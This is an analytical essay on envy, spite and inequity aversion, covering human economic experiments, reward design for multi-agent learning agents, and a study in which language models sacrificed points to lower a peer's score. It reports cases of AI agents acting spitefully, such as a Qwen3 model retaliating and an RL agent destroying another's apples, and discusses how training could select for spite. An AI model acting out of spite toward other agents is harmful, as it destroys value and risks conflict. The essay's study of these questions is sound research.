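The envy term fits the players' choice of targets, but it fits their response to price poorly. For a player who is behind both favored players and ahead of the fourth, the condition derived earlier implies that burning raises utility if the envy weight α is above 0.06 at the lowest price, 0.375 at a price of 0.1, and 1.5 at a price of 0.25. (A guilt weight of 0.6 lowers the last figure to 1.2.) Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0.5 and another 40% have an α of 1 or 4, so 70% of players in this position would burn at a price of 0.1, but only 10% would at 0.25. In the experiment, the share of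 players who burned did not depend on the price, though they burned less at the highest price, about 525 doblons on average compared with 940 at the lower ones.

Everyone made their burning decisions at the same time, so nobody could respond to an attack, but some players may have burned because they expected one. One favored player, sure of losing money to the others, wrote afterwards, "I fried them first". In another experiment, Zizzo, in *Fear the Evil Eye*, removed this motive by carrying out the decisions of only one randomly chosen player, so a player whose burning counted could lose nothing to the others. Almost half of the players still burned, destroying about 23% of the others' earnings. The figure in the first experiment was higher, at 48.7%, but three people could burn the same player's money there, so the second result is not clearly milder.

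### Closing a gap, repaying harm, or wanting others to have less

Someone who burns a richer player's money may want to close the gap, to repay a harm, or to see others have less. These motives would lead to different choices.

A person who wants to close a gap targets whoever is ahead, regardless of what they did, and stops once the two are level. The envy term in the Fehr–Schmidt formula describes this motive. A person who wants to repay a harm targets whoever caused it, even someone who is still poorer, and the formula has no term for this. A person who wants others to have less may target anyone and has no reason to stop at equality. This motive is a form of spite, a desire to frustrate what others want, and it requires a negative guilt weight in the formula.

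Dawes, Fowler and colleagues (2007), in *Egalitarian motives in humans*, tested what people do when nobody has caused any harm. A computer assigned random incomes to 120 students in groups of four. The groups changed in each of the five rounds, and no two students met twice. Each student saw the others' incomes and could pay one unit to lower or raise another student's income by three.

Over the five rounds, 68% of the students cut someone's income at least once and 74% raised someone's. Above-average earners received 71% of the cuts, and below-average earners received 62% of the gifts. The cuts did not become rarer with experience, and students whose income had just been cut did not make more cuts in the next round. Since nobody had earned their income, this is good evidence that people respond to the gap itself. The gifts also show that many people will help those with less when they can,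 an option the envious agent in Take apples did not have.

Dawes and colleagues conclude that their results favor models like Fehr and Schmidt's, in which people care about who has what, over a rival model in which people care only about their own share of the total. However, the Fehr–Schmidt formula wrongly predicts that the poorest student won't pay for cuts. If that student pays 1 to cut another student's payoff by 3, the gap between them narrows by 2, but the gaps to the other two students widen by 1 each. The sum of the gaps stays the same, so the poorest student loses 1 in utility from every cut, however high the envy weight. In the experiment, the poorest students spent 96% more on cuts than the richest.

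The poorest may have been counting on gifts to lift them off the bottom. Or one large gap may bother people more than several small gaps with the same total. For example, suppose a student is behind three others by 15, 3 and 3, and the penalty grows with the square of each gap. Narrowing the first gap to 13 then lowers the total penalty, even if the other two grow to 4. The reward that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents doesn't square the gaps, so it gives an agent in last place less reason to cut the leader's payoff than people seem to have.

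### Does it matter who caused the gap?

People who get cheated usually end up with less than the cheat, so they could be punishing the loss or the gap. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012) separated these motives in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*. They recruited 560 people online and paired them. One player started with $0.70, and the partner could take $0.20 of it. The first player could then pay $0.10 to cut the partner's income by $0.30.

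The loss was always $0.20, but the partner's starting money varied. A partner who started with $0.10 still had less than the victim after taking the money ($0.30 versus $0.50). One who started with $0.30 drew level, and one who started with $0.70 moved ahead, to $0.90. Taking led to more punishment only in this last case, where paying to punish raises the victim's inequity-averse utility if α is above 0.5. Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that people punish because they dislike being behind, and found no evidence that they wanted to retaliate for the loss.

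About 12% of people also punished partners who had taken nothing, although these partners never had more than the punisher. Neither envy nor retaliation can explain this. It could be spite, or careless clicking when little money was at stake.

The review *Punishment* (2019) cites nine studies in which people responded to inequality at least as strongly as to losses. But Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, pointed out a gap in Raihani and McAuliffe's design. In their experiment, nobody could fall behind without also being robbed. Marczyk added conditions in which the other player destroyed 20 of the participant's points without gaining any, or gained 20 points at nobody's expense. The 309 participants could then deduct 30 points from the other player for free. (The other player was fictitious.)

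| What the other player did | Share who deducted when still ahead | When level | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took 20 points from the participant | 39% | 47% | 75% |
| Destroyed 20 of the participant's points | 53% | 51% | 63% |
| Gained 20 points at nobody's expense | 19% | 14% | 18% |

The most useful comparison is between the last two figures in the right-hand column. In both cases the participant ended up 20 points behind, but 63% deducted after losing points and only 18% after the other player had gained some. When nobody had lost anything, being behind made no difference to how often people deducted. In the formula, the free deduction turns a deficit of 20 into a lead of 10. The resulting gain is 20α − 10β, which is positive for any envious person whose guilt weight (β) is no larger than their envy weight (α). Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, about 70% of people should therefore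 have deducted.

The 75% figure after taking is less informative than it looks, because taking moves points from one player to the other, which left the participant 40 points behind instead of 20.

Marczyk's result seems to contradict that of Dawes and colleagues. The difference may come partly from how they counted. Each student in the Dawes study had fifteen chances to cut an income, three in each of five rounds, so 68% could have done it at least once even if the rate per chance was low. But that doesn't explain why the students aimed at high earners. Marczyk suggests that they expected the rich to give nothing to others and punished them for it in advance, which is possible but hard to reconcile with the money the richest students gave away.

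The size of the gap seems to me a likelier explanation, and it would fit a penalty that grows faster than the gap.

In a questionnaire at the end of the experiment by Dawes and colleagues, 75% of the students said they would be annoyed at someone who had 37 tokens to their 23, but only 46% at someone who had 22 to their 19. Marczyk's participants had 100 points to the other player's 120, a gap proportionally closer to the second case, and the 20 points were worth only five cents.

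Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016), in *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, repeated the stealing game with 2,400 people and found that punishment also varied by country. Players in the United States punished thieves more than non-thieves even when they were not behind, and even more when they were. They rarely punished partners who had stolen nothing. Players in India punished more overall, and they punished thieves and non-thieves alike unless a theft had put them behind. Only 176 of the potential punishers lived in India, so the comparison needs repeating, but the results give some support to retaliation and spite as motives for punishment, alongside envy.

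### Punishment that cannot close the gap, or goes past it

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) also isolated the envy motive by making it impossible to satisfy: they set the cost of a sanction equal to the damage it did. A punisher who pays 1 to take 1 from someone leaves the gap between them unchanged and falls further behind anyone else who is ahead. Punishing therefore lowers the punisher's Fehr–Schmidt utility at every envy weight, yet cooperators in the experiment still punished defectors.

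Dawes and colleagues object that such a sanction can still reduce inequality in the group. Suppose three players have 10, 20 and 30, and the middle one pays 1 to take 1 from the richest. The gap between those two is still 10, but both are now closer to the poorest. The objection is fair for egalitarian motives in general, but the Fehr–Schmidt formula still doesn't explain the sanction, because the middle player would pay 1 and gain at most β/2 from a smaller lead over the poorest.

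Bone and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Bone and Raihani that used only two players, so Dawes and colleagues' objection does not apply to it. Players in this experiment also often punished when doing so could not reduce the gap. This favors retaliation, or spite, over envy as the motive for at least some of the punishment.

In the same 2015 experiment, punishers could choose how much to punish. As Marczyk describes it, the most common choice was to bring the thief exactly level with the punisher, as the envy term would predict. But when Houser and Xiao (2010) let people pay a fixed price for any amount of punishment, the most common choice left the punisher ahead. Some people apparently want this extra damage, which an envy term alone would not reward.

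Children also level down. Marczyk describes a study by Blake and colleagues (2015), in which pairs of children aged 4 to 15 from seven societies received offers of food. One child could accept the offer, or reject it and leave both with nothing. In every society, children often rejected offers of one piece for themselves and four for the other child. In the formula, rejecting this offer scores higher than accepting it if α is above one-third. The other child had done nothing, so the motive can't be retaliation against that child. Marczyk suggests that the children may have been protesting to the experimenter, who had made the offer.

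These preferences can also change. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024) had people decide on behalf of someone who disliked being ahead as well as behind. Afterwards, the participants more often turned down unequal offers in their own favor, even though doing so left both sides with nothing.

### Advantages that people consider undeserved

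In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, poorer players burned roughly one extra doblon for each doblon the target had received as a gift, and considerably less for each doblon won by betting. The favored players showed the opposite pattern. An envy term can't explain either result, because a doblon adds the same amount to the gap wherever it came from. However, nearly all the rich players were also favored, so the effect of undeserved money is hard to separate from the effect of wealth.

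A more recent experiment kept wealth constant. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first had people count emojis in five pictures for a bonus of £1 (100 tokens). Some of them could look up a language model's answers. Then 491 other people each had 40 tokens they could spend to destroy these bonuses. Each token spent removed 5 tokens from a bonus.

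The deciders destroyed about 10% of a target's bonus if the target had no access to the language model, 14% if the target had used it for one picture, and 36% if the target had used it for all five. Every target had counted correctly and earned the same bonus, so the payoff gap was the same in each case and can't explain the rise. With the fixed fees included, the deciders were ahead of the targets, £2.65 to £2.00.

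Niszczota and Grützner link their findings to inequity aversion, but the Fehr–Schmidt penalty would have been the same for every target. The deciders seem to have responded to how little effort the target had put in. They saw all the levels of use one after another, which may have encouraged them to vary their punishment by level. The 10% they destroyed when the target had taken no shortcut is harder to explain by effort and could reflect envy of the bonus, spite or error.

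A reward modeled more closely on people would therefore have to depend on how a gap arose as well as its size. It would give an agent less reason to attack a careful harvester that was ahead, but it might still produce feuds, because people also retaliate.

### Language models in a points game

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models for behavior that looks like envy. None of the models had been trained on an inequity-averse reward. Each one chose among four options that gave points to itself and to a peer, which the prompt identified as another of the models. The researchers then told it whether it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and let it change its choice. Finally, they told it which option the peer had supposedly picked and let it change its choice again. They made up the peer's moves, so no two models played each other. With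 56 pairings, four status messages and four peer moves, they collected 896 conversations for each of three sets of payoffs.

The table lists the payoffs, with the model's own points first, and what the two-player Fehr–Schmidt formula implies about them.

| | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| Option B | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
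| Option C | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| Option D | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |
| B is better than A if | 2α − 2β > 1 | 2α − 3β > 1 | 4α − 3β > 1 |
| C is better than B if | Never | β < −2 | Never |

The names of the payoff sets are misleading. In the "constant gap" set, option A leaves the model 2 points behind and the other options leave it 2 points ahead. Ramamoorthy and colleagues say that earning more also widens the model's lead in the "increasing gap" set, but the lead grows from B to D as the model's own points fall.

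Choosing B over A fits both inequity aversion and a simple preference for being ahead. The model gives up one point and is no longer behind. With the middle set of payoffs and no guilt, an envy weight above 0.5 is enough for inequity aversion to favor B. But B replaces a deficit of 2 with a lead of 3, which is no more equal, and none of the options gives both sides the same payoff.

With the middle payoffs, a model that chose C or D over B would give up two or five more points to extend a lead it already had, which lowers its utility at any guilt weight of zero or more. This assumes that the model compares only the points in the current choice. If it also counts earlier scores, and the prompt has put it so far behind that every option only reduces its deficit, C becomes better than B once α is above 2.

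### What the models chose

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time with the first set of payoffs and kept choosing it with the second. If the Fehr–Schmidt formula describes these models at all, and their guilt weights are not negative, their envy weights (α) are above 0.5. If they also counted earlier scores, sticking with B when far behind would put α below 2. The range from 0.5 to 2 includes the value of 1 that Fehr and Schmidt assigned to 30% of people. These bounds are rough, because a model may also choose B simply because it looks moderate.

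Llama 4 Maverick went further and switched to options that greatly reduced the peer's payoff while also reducing its own. This could reflect either a strong aversion to being behind or a preference for the peer to have less, depending on whether the model was taking earlier scores into account.

In the most striking case, a Qwen3 model first chose A, then switched to C after an aggressive move by the peer. It gave up four points, apparently going from 5 to 1, while the peer fell from 7 to −1. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite. Inequity aversion can't explain the switch to C, because the model could have had the same lead of 2 by choosing B and giving up only one point. This holds even if earlier scores count, because B and C change the gap by the same amount. The model may have been retaliating, trying to lower the peer's score for its own sake, or making a mistake.

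Some of these choices may be mistakes. When DeepSeek explained a choice of D in another conversation, it said that a result of −3 for itself and −4 for the peer favored the peer, although the peer's result was worse.

The scores that Ramamoorthy and colleagues computed do little to settle this question. They describe the first score as a measure of how much a model prioritizes its own points, but it is 0 when the model takes as many points as it can and 1 when it takes as few as it can. They report that self-interest increased from the first set of payoffs to the third, but under their formula the increase means that models gave up a larger share of the points available to them. They also say that Claude and DeepSeek cared less about their lead with the second set, because their score for it dropped. But the second set offers a larger maximum lead, so a model that chooses B both times drops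 from 1 to 0.8 without changing its choice.

The paper's labels for the models' explanations are also doubtful. In one passage labeled non-envious, GPT-5-mini rejects A because the peer would gain more and leave the model worse off by comparison. The envy term rewards giving up a point for exactly that reason.

The researchers also gave the models questionnaires designed to measure envy in people. When an item described a more intelligent rival, Gemini 2.0 Flash called the situation infuriating and proposed looking for weaknesses to exploit. But the item had already said that the rival's intelligence was hard to bear, and on another questionnaire the same model rated itself more modestly than any other model did. Ramamoorthy and colleagues caution that models may describe emotions they do not have. The points game is better evidence because the models had to make choices, although the points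 were worth nothing outside the conversation.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently. A better test would follow Marczyk and vary whether the peer got ahead by lowering the model's score or without lowering anyone's. It would also include an option that gives both the same score, so that a model can choose equality instead of having to finish behind or ahead.

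## Does aversion to being behind make bargaining break down?

An agent can also lower a better-off agent's payoff by refusing a deal from which both would profit. Envy makes such refusals more likely, but whether bargaining breaks down depends on whether the agent making the offer knows how strong the envy is. If it knows, it can offer just enough to be accepted, and the envious agent gets a larger share while the group's total stays the same. If it has to guess, it may do best by making offers that some agents refuse.

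Economists study this with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so a refusal is leveling down. A responder who refuses an offer of 20% gives up that 20% to destroy the proposer's 80%.

### The smallest acceptable share

Let the sum be 1 and the responder's share s. If s is less than half, the responder ends up 1 − 2s behind the proposer, so accepting gives it a utility of

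s − α(1 − 2s)

Refusing leaves both with nothing, which is worth zero. The responder therefore accepts if s is above

α/(1 + 2α)

Fehr and Schmidt derived this threshold and noted that it rises steeply at first. An envy weight (α) of a third makes a responder refuse any offer below 20%. The threshold approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it, so an envious responder always accepts an equal split. It also accepts more than half if its guilt weight is below 1, because rejecting the offer would remove its lead only by leaving both players with nothing.

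The last column of the table shows what happens if the responder learns from smoothed rewards with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, which multiply the envy penalty by about 8.5. The calculation assumes that the two agents start level and earn nothing after the deal.

| Envy weight | Smallest acceptable share | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

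With smoothing, even a modest envy weight makes an agent refuse almost any unequal offer.

### How often people refuse

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Responders refused less often when the share offered was larger or more money was at stake. When they had to state in advance which offers they would accept, the refusal rate was about 13 percentage points higher.

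The average of 16.2% understates how willing people are to refuse a bad offer, because most proposers avoid making one. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, only about 4% of offers were below 20% of the money. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, most responders refuse offers of 20% or less.

These figures are roughly what the formula predicts. In Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, 70% of people would refuse an offer of 20% and 40% would refuse 30%. Almost half of the Kenyan farmers in an experiment described in CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* refused 30%. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and put the average human envy weight at 0.467. Someone with that weight would refuse anything below about 24%.

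But people may refuse offers for reasons other than the gap, as they may when they burn other people's money. Rotemberg, in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, explains refusals as anger at a proposer who has shown too little generosity, and argues that this explanation requires more plausible parameter values than Fehr and Schmidt's model does. Cooper and Dutcher, in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, found that a person was less likely to accept a given offer after receiving a larger one, and that responders refused low offers more often as they gained experience. The Fehr–Schmidt threshold is fixed, so it can't explain either change. Models in which people return kindness and unkindness fit Cooper and Dutcher's data best.

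### A proposer that knows, and one that has to guess

A selfish proposer that knows the responder's envy weight, α, offers the threshold share and keeps the rest. The responder is indifferent at exactly the threshold, so in practice the proposer would add a tiny amount. A selfish responder gets next to nothing, one with α = 0.5 gets 0.25, and one with α = 5 gets 0.45. No payoff is lost, because the responder never refuses.

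Envy increases the responder's extrinsic reward but not its total reward. At the threshold, the envy penalty exactly cancels the responder's share, so its utility is zero, the same as a selfish responder gets from an offer of nothing. The group doesn't gain either, because the two shares add up to 1 whatever the offer. In this game, envy can only move money from the proposer to the responder or, if the responder rejects the offer, destroy it.

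Now suppose the proposer doesn't know the weight, but thinks it is 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2. It has two sensible options:

- Offer 0.25, which only the less envious responder accepts. The proposer keeps 0.75 with probability 0.8, or 0.6 on average.
- Offer 0.45, which both accept. The proposer keeps 0.55 for certain.

The lower offer earns more, so the proposer makes it, and one bargain in five fails. Neither side has made a mistake, since the proposer correctly judged the risk worth taking and the strongly envious responder prefers no deal to the one on offer. That responder ends with nothing, although it would have received 0.25 if its envy weight had been 0.5.

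More envy in the population can reduce failures. If the probability of meeting a strongly envious responder rises above 3/11, or about 27%, proposers do better with the safe offer, and every bargain succeeds. Failures are therefore most common just below that threshold, where strong envy causes many refusals but is still too rare for proposers to accommodate it.

A guilt term in the proposer can also prevent the failures. If the proposer's guilt weight is β, the low offer is worth 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.5β) to it and the safe offer is worth about 0.55 − 0.09β, so the safe offer is better when β is above about 0.18. The weight of 0.05 used in the 2018 experiments would be too small, at least without smoothing.

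By the same calculation, a selfish proposer facing the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed does best by offering a third of the total. Everyone accepts this except the 10% with an α of 4, so one bargain in ten fails. Real responders refuse more often, which could mean that proposers misjudge them or that the formula leaves out some of responders' reasons for refusing.

A proposer that learns by trial and error could discover the threshold of a partner it meets repeatedly, though the partner would refuse some early offers. If it meets strangers from a mixed population, it may learn that the low offer earns the most, and refusals will continue. The gridworld experiments can't show which happens, because their agents had no way to make offers to each other.

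### When an envious agent cannot block the deal

An envious responder has bargaining power only because it can destroy the proposer's share. Fehr and Schmidt also analyzed a game in which one proposer faces several responders, any of whom can accept the offer. If one responder is going to accept, the others can't prevent the inequality by refusing and would only give up their own chance of being paid. In equilibrium the responders may therefore accept an offer of zero, however envious they are.

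Responders may also hold out together, but for less than a single responder could. Four responders with an envy weight of 5 and no guilt can sustain an offer of at most 0.36, compared with 0.45 for one. If one of the four has no envy, the offer falls to zero. When Werner Güth, Nadège Marchand and Jean-Louis Rullière ran such a game with people, 71% of responders were willing to accept zero by the fifth and last round, and the average offer had fallen to 15%. Fehr and Schmidt caution that this was a single small experiment.

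Bargaining can still break down under competition if one agent can destroy the deal by itself. In another variant that Fehr and Schmidt describe, several proposers compete, and the proposer whose offer the responder chooses can then withdraw it. An envious proposer that has offered most of the money to the responder may withdraw and leave everyone with nothing.

### Spite and the felt cost of conflict

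In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton worry about much larger breakdowns, in which powerful AI systems fight instead of settling. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". A spiteful agent may want to harm everyone, only those it thinks have wronged it, or only members of a particular group. An agent that punishes only to deter future harm is not spiteful by this definition.

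Conflict usually leaves both sides with less than a settlement would, but each may risk it because it is unsure how much the other will concede. Macé and colleagues argue that spite makes this risk more attractive. A spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as a benefit, so a destructive conflict seems less bad to it. It also values winning more because the other side ends up with less. They add that spite does not by definition raise the expected losses from conflict. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer that expects refusals may make a better offer.

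In the same way, the envy term reduces the utility a responder loses by refusing an offer. A selfish responder that refuses an offer of 0.4 loses 0.4. With α = 1, accepting is worth only 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the responder loses half as much by refusing. With α = 2, accepting is worth 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so it loses nothing.

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could select for spite, even if no developer intended it.

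First, spite could serve as a commitment device. If others believe that an agent will accept heavy losses in a conflict, they concede more, and training rewards the agent for the concessions. The informed proposer's offer, for example, rises with the responder's envy weight. This works only if others can observe the preference. In the example where the proposer has to guess, the strongly envious responder earns 0 and the less envious one 0.25, so selection on extrinsic reward would favor less envy. Macé and colleagues cite a similar result from models of evolving preferences, in which selection does not favor concern for others' payoffs, kind or spiteful, if nobody can observe it.

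Second, harming others may directly help an agent score well. If developers keep only the highest-scoring agent in a group, lowering the others' scores helps an agent as much as raising its own.

The third route is through human data. An agent trained to imitate people, or to infer what they want, may learn spite from people who give up some of their own payoff to retaliate, for example by refusing a stranger's offer in a one-off ultimatum game.

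Finally, an agent may learn something useful in training but generalize it badly. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that cooperate because each would punish any defection forever. If nobody defects during training, no agent carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness.

An inequity-averse reward differs from all four because the designer writes the motive into the reward. It is closest to the second, since the agent's score rises when a better-off agent loses. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute instead of relative performance, but an envy term makes relative performance count for any agent that is behind. Their main concern, though, is the goals an agent acquires, which may differ from the reward used in training. An agent that often gained by harming others might come to pursue harm for its own sake, or it might only learn when to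 fire a beam. The Harvest results can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Is the envy term a form of spite?

Aversion to being behind arguably counts as spite, because the definition requires only that an agent have a motive to harm "under some conditions", and being behind is such a condition. The motive is also intrinsic. In Take apples, the envious agent destroyed the other agent's apples without gaining any for itself or deterring future harm.

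The algebra supports this view. A spiteful agent could have a utility of x − κy, where x is its own payoff, y is the other's and κ is the strength of its spite. An envious agent that is behind has a utility of (1 + α)x − αy. Dividing by 1 + α doesn't change its choices and gives

x − [α/(1 + α)] × y

This is the spiteful utility with κ = α/(1 + α), so as long as the agent is behind or level, it makes the same choices as a spiteful agent with that κ. An envy weight α of 1 corresponds to a κ of 0.5, and an α of 5 to a κ of about 0.83.

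The case against calling envy spite is that the envy term depends only on the gap. The agent gains the same amount from closing the gap by 3 whether the other agent gives those 3 units away gladly or loses them against its will. An agent that wanted to frustrate others would care about the difference. Unlike a spiteful agent, the envious agent also gains nothing from harming the other agent past the point of equality. In the ultimatum game, it accepts half the money whatever its envy weight, while a spiteful agent with κ = 2 would refuse anything below two-thirds.

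The difference between envy and spite matters more in a risky conflict. Suppose two agents can divide 10 units peacefully or fight. Fighting destroys 4 units, and each agent has an even chance of winning the other 6 and leaving its opponent with nothing. A selfish agent accepts any offer above 3, its average payoff from fighting. A spiteful agent with κ = 0.5 demands at least 4.3. An envious agent with α = 1 would make the same choices as this spiteful agent in the ultimatum game when offered less than half. Here it demands only 3.3, and no envy weight would raise its demand above 3.5.

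The envious agent has two reasons to settle. If it loses, it ends up 6 behind, a larger gap than in most settlements. If it wins, it gains nothing from the part of the other agent's loss that puts the envious agent ahead. Macé and colleagues' second mechanism, the greater reward for winning, is therefore much weaker for envy than for spite.

The envy term technically meets the definition of spite if wanting another agent to have less counts as wanting to frustrate its preferences, but an envious agent does harm in order to close a gap. For predicting conflict, whether envy counts as spite matters less than the kind of conflict. Envy is as dangerous as spite when an agent that is behind can reduce both sides to the same level, and considerably less dangerous when fighting might leave that agent further behind.

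### Does envy protect an agent from exploitation?

The main argument for keeping an envy term is that it deters exploitation. Guilt-averse agents can keep giving to partners that give nothing back, and a selfish responder must accept whatever a proposer offers. An envious responder can credibly threaten to reject a low offer, because it would rather carry out the threat than give in.

People seem to make larger offers when the other side can refuse. Robert Forsythe and colleagues found significantly larger offers in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, in which the recipient has no say. *Social preferences across different populations* extended the comparison to 96 ultimatum results and 144 dictator results. It found no statistically detectable difference in less developed countries, so the evidence that the threat of refusal deters low offers comes mostly from richer countries.

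Deterrence benefits the responder, but it benefits the group only if exploitation would have shrunk the total payoff. That is the case in a public-goods game, where free riding can end all contributions, but not in the ultimatum game, where the total is fixed unless the responder refuses.

The threat also doesn't require envy. A responder that always refuses less than 0.4 gets the same offer from an informed proposer as one with α = 2, whatever its reason for refusing. But it is hard to train a responder to do this. If it plays once with each proposer and learns from extrinsic reward alone, it will learn to accept, because each refusal loses the offered share and gains nothing in return. With the envy term, refusing a low offer yields more reward than accepting it. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behavior, but to deter it rather than out of a desire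 to harm the offender. They acknowledge that developers don't yet have good tests for telling these motives apart.

Macé and colleagues also raise the main objection to their proposal. If developers make an AI system less spiteful, competitors who can tell may offer it worse deals. This would be especially bad if the system shares human values and its competitors do not. The researchers expect the effect to be small because competitors will probably not adjust their behavior much. Competitors may not know what shaped the system's preferences, or may have already committed to a bargaining strategy. Efforts to reduce spite are also most likely to matter when developers have failed to give the system the goals they intended, and in that case a worse deal for the system is not a loss for human values. Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

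The argument about competitors' limited knowledge can be made stronger. If a proposer can't observe a responder's envy, the envy doesn't improve the offer and only leads to refusals. In the earlier example, if a designer lowers one responder's envy weight from 5 to 0.5 without the proposer noticing, that responder's share rises from 0 to 0.25 and the deal goes through.

The argument is weaker if many developers make the same change, because proposers will eventually notice that refusals have become rarer. Suppose 30% of responders have an envy weight of 5 and the rest have 0.5. Proposers offer 0.45, which everyone accepts. If developers cut the strongly envious share to 20%, proposers switch to offering 0.25. The less envious responders lose almost half of their payoff, and one bargain in five now fails. Failures become rare again only if strong envy becomes much rarer, and offers still stay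 at 0.25.

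## Which rewards encourage cooperation without paying agents to harm others?

A designer can make agents care about each other without rewarding them for each other's losses, either by leaving out the envy term or by counting other agents' payoffs as a benefit. Both changes have drawbacks. In Clean Up, for example, purely benevolent agents earned about six times as much as selfish ones but left the poorest agent with nothing.

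### The leveling-down objection

Parfit set out the leveling-down objection in *Equality or Priority?* (1995) against the view that inequality is bad in itself, whatever its causes and effects. Suppose a disaster reduces the better-off to the level of everyone else. On this view, the outcome must be better in one respect because the inequality is gone, even though some people are worse off and nobody is better off. Critics reply that it is better in no respect, so inequality is not bad in itself. The objection does not apply to people who mind inequality only when it results from wrongdoing.

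Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* (2000), answered the objection by rejecting its hidden premise that one outcome can't be better than another in any respect unless it is better for someone. If the wicked fare better than saints, he thinks that is bad in one respect even if changing it would benefit nobody. He also holds that equality is only one value among several, so blinding everyone who can see would make the world better with respect to equality but far worse overall.

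An inequity-averse agent has no other value to outweigh the gain in equality, because its reward never counts another agent's loss as a loss. A designer could add one. Suppose an agent with payoff x is behind another with payoff y, and its reward also includes b times the other's payoff:

x − α(y − x) + b·y = (1 + α)x + (b − α)y

The other agent's loss now lowers the reward if b is greater than the envy weight α. If b equals α, the other agent's payoff drops out of the reward and the agent is effectively selfish. With two agents, then, a formula that includes envy avoids rewarding harm only if benevolence at least cancels the envy.

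Parfit's alternative is the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A person's priority depends on how much they have, regardless of what others have. He compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

One way to put the priority view into numbers is to add up the square roots of the payoffs. Payoffs of 4 and 10 score 2 + 3.16 = 5.16. Sharing the total equally, at 7 each, raises the score to 5.29. Leveling down to 4 each lowers the score to 4, although it doesn't lower the poorer agent's inequity-averse reward.

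### A test for rewards

The leveling-down objection suggests a simple test. A reward function rewards harm if lowering one agent's payoff, while every other payoff stays fixed, ever raises another agent's reward.

The table shows how the reward of an agent with a payoff of 4 changes when the other agent's payoff falls from 10 to 4. The agent's own payoff is x and the other's is y. The verdict covers all positions, including those where the agent is ahead.

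| Reward | Formula for two agents | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, α = 1 | x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0) | −2 | 4 | Fails |
| Guilt only | x − β·max(x − y, 0) | 4 | 4 | Passes |
| Share of the others' average payoff, b = 0.5 | x + b·y | 9 | 6 | Passes |
| Social value orientation, weighted sum at 45° | x + cos 45°·x + sin 45°·y | 13.9 | 9.7 | Passes |
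| Social value orientation, target of 45° | x − w × (distance of arctan(y/x) from 45°) | 4 − 23w | 4 | Fails |
| Worst-off payoff | min(x, y) | 4 | 4 | Passes |
| Nash welfare | √((1 + x)(1 + y)) − 1 | 6.4 | 4 | Passes |
| Altruism-and-fairness utility | (0.3·x^0.2 + 0.7·y^0.2)^5 | 7.7 | 4 | Passes |

Rewards based on guilt or the worst-off payoff neither encourage nor discourage harming a richer agent, because that agent's loss leaves the reward unchanged. An agent trained on either therefore has no reason to hold back if an attack would bring in an extra apple. Both rewards can also discourage earning. A strong guilt weight rewards an agent for leaving apples uneaten, and an agent trained purely on the worst-off payoff gains nothing by eating unless it is the poorest.

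The weighted sum doesn't reward agents for harming others at any angle from 0° to 90°. The target-angle reward does so at every target below 90°, because an agent whose angle is too large can reduce it by lowering the other agent's payoff. A target of exactly 90° wouldn't reward this, but the agent could then reduce its penalty by giving up its own payoff.

Mohamed and colleagues use Nash welfare to evaluate groups of agents, not to train them. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, they count any negative return as zero. An agent trained on this measure would have a reason not to fine another agent into debt, but once the other agent was in debt, fining it further would not lower the first agent's reward.

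Passing the test doesn't mean that an agent will never do harm, because in practice other things do change. Suppose one of five agents fires a time-out beam, its target misses 2.5 apples, and the shooter gets to eat one more. If the shooter's reward includes b times the others' average payoff, it changes by

1 − b × 2.5/4

Without smoothing, the shot increases the shooter's reward unless b is above 1.6. The test identifies rewards that make harm attractive for its own sake, but a reward that passes may still be too weak to stop an agent from harming others to benefit itself.

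### Altruism and fairness in one formula

Wei and colleagues designed their utility to combine concern for others with a preference for equality. For two agents it is

u = [s·xᵖ + (1 − s)·yᵖ]^(1/p)

where s is the weight on the agent's own payoff and p, which is at most 1, sets how much inequality matters. At p = 1 the utility is a weighted average, and inequality has no effect. (The paper gives this value as 0, which doesn't fit its own formula.) As p approaches 0, the utility becomes a weighted geometric mean, close to Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the payoff of the worse-off agent. The formula thus connects three of the rewards in the table.

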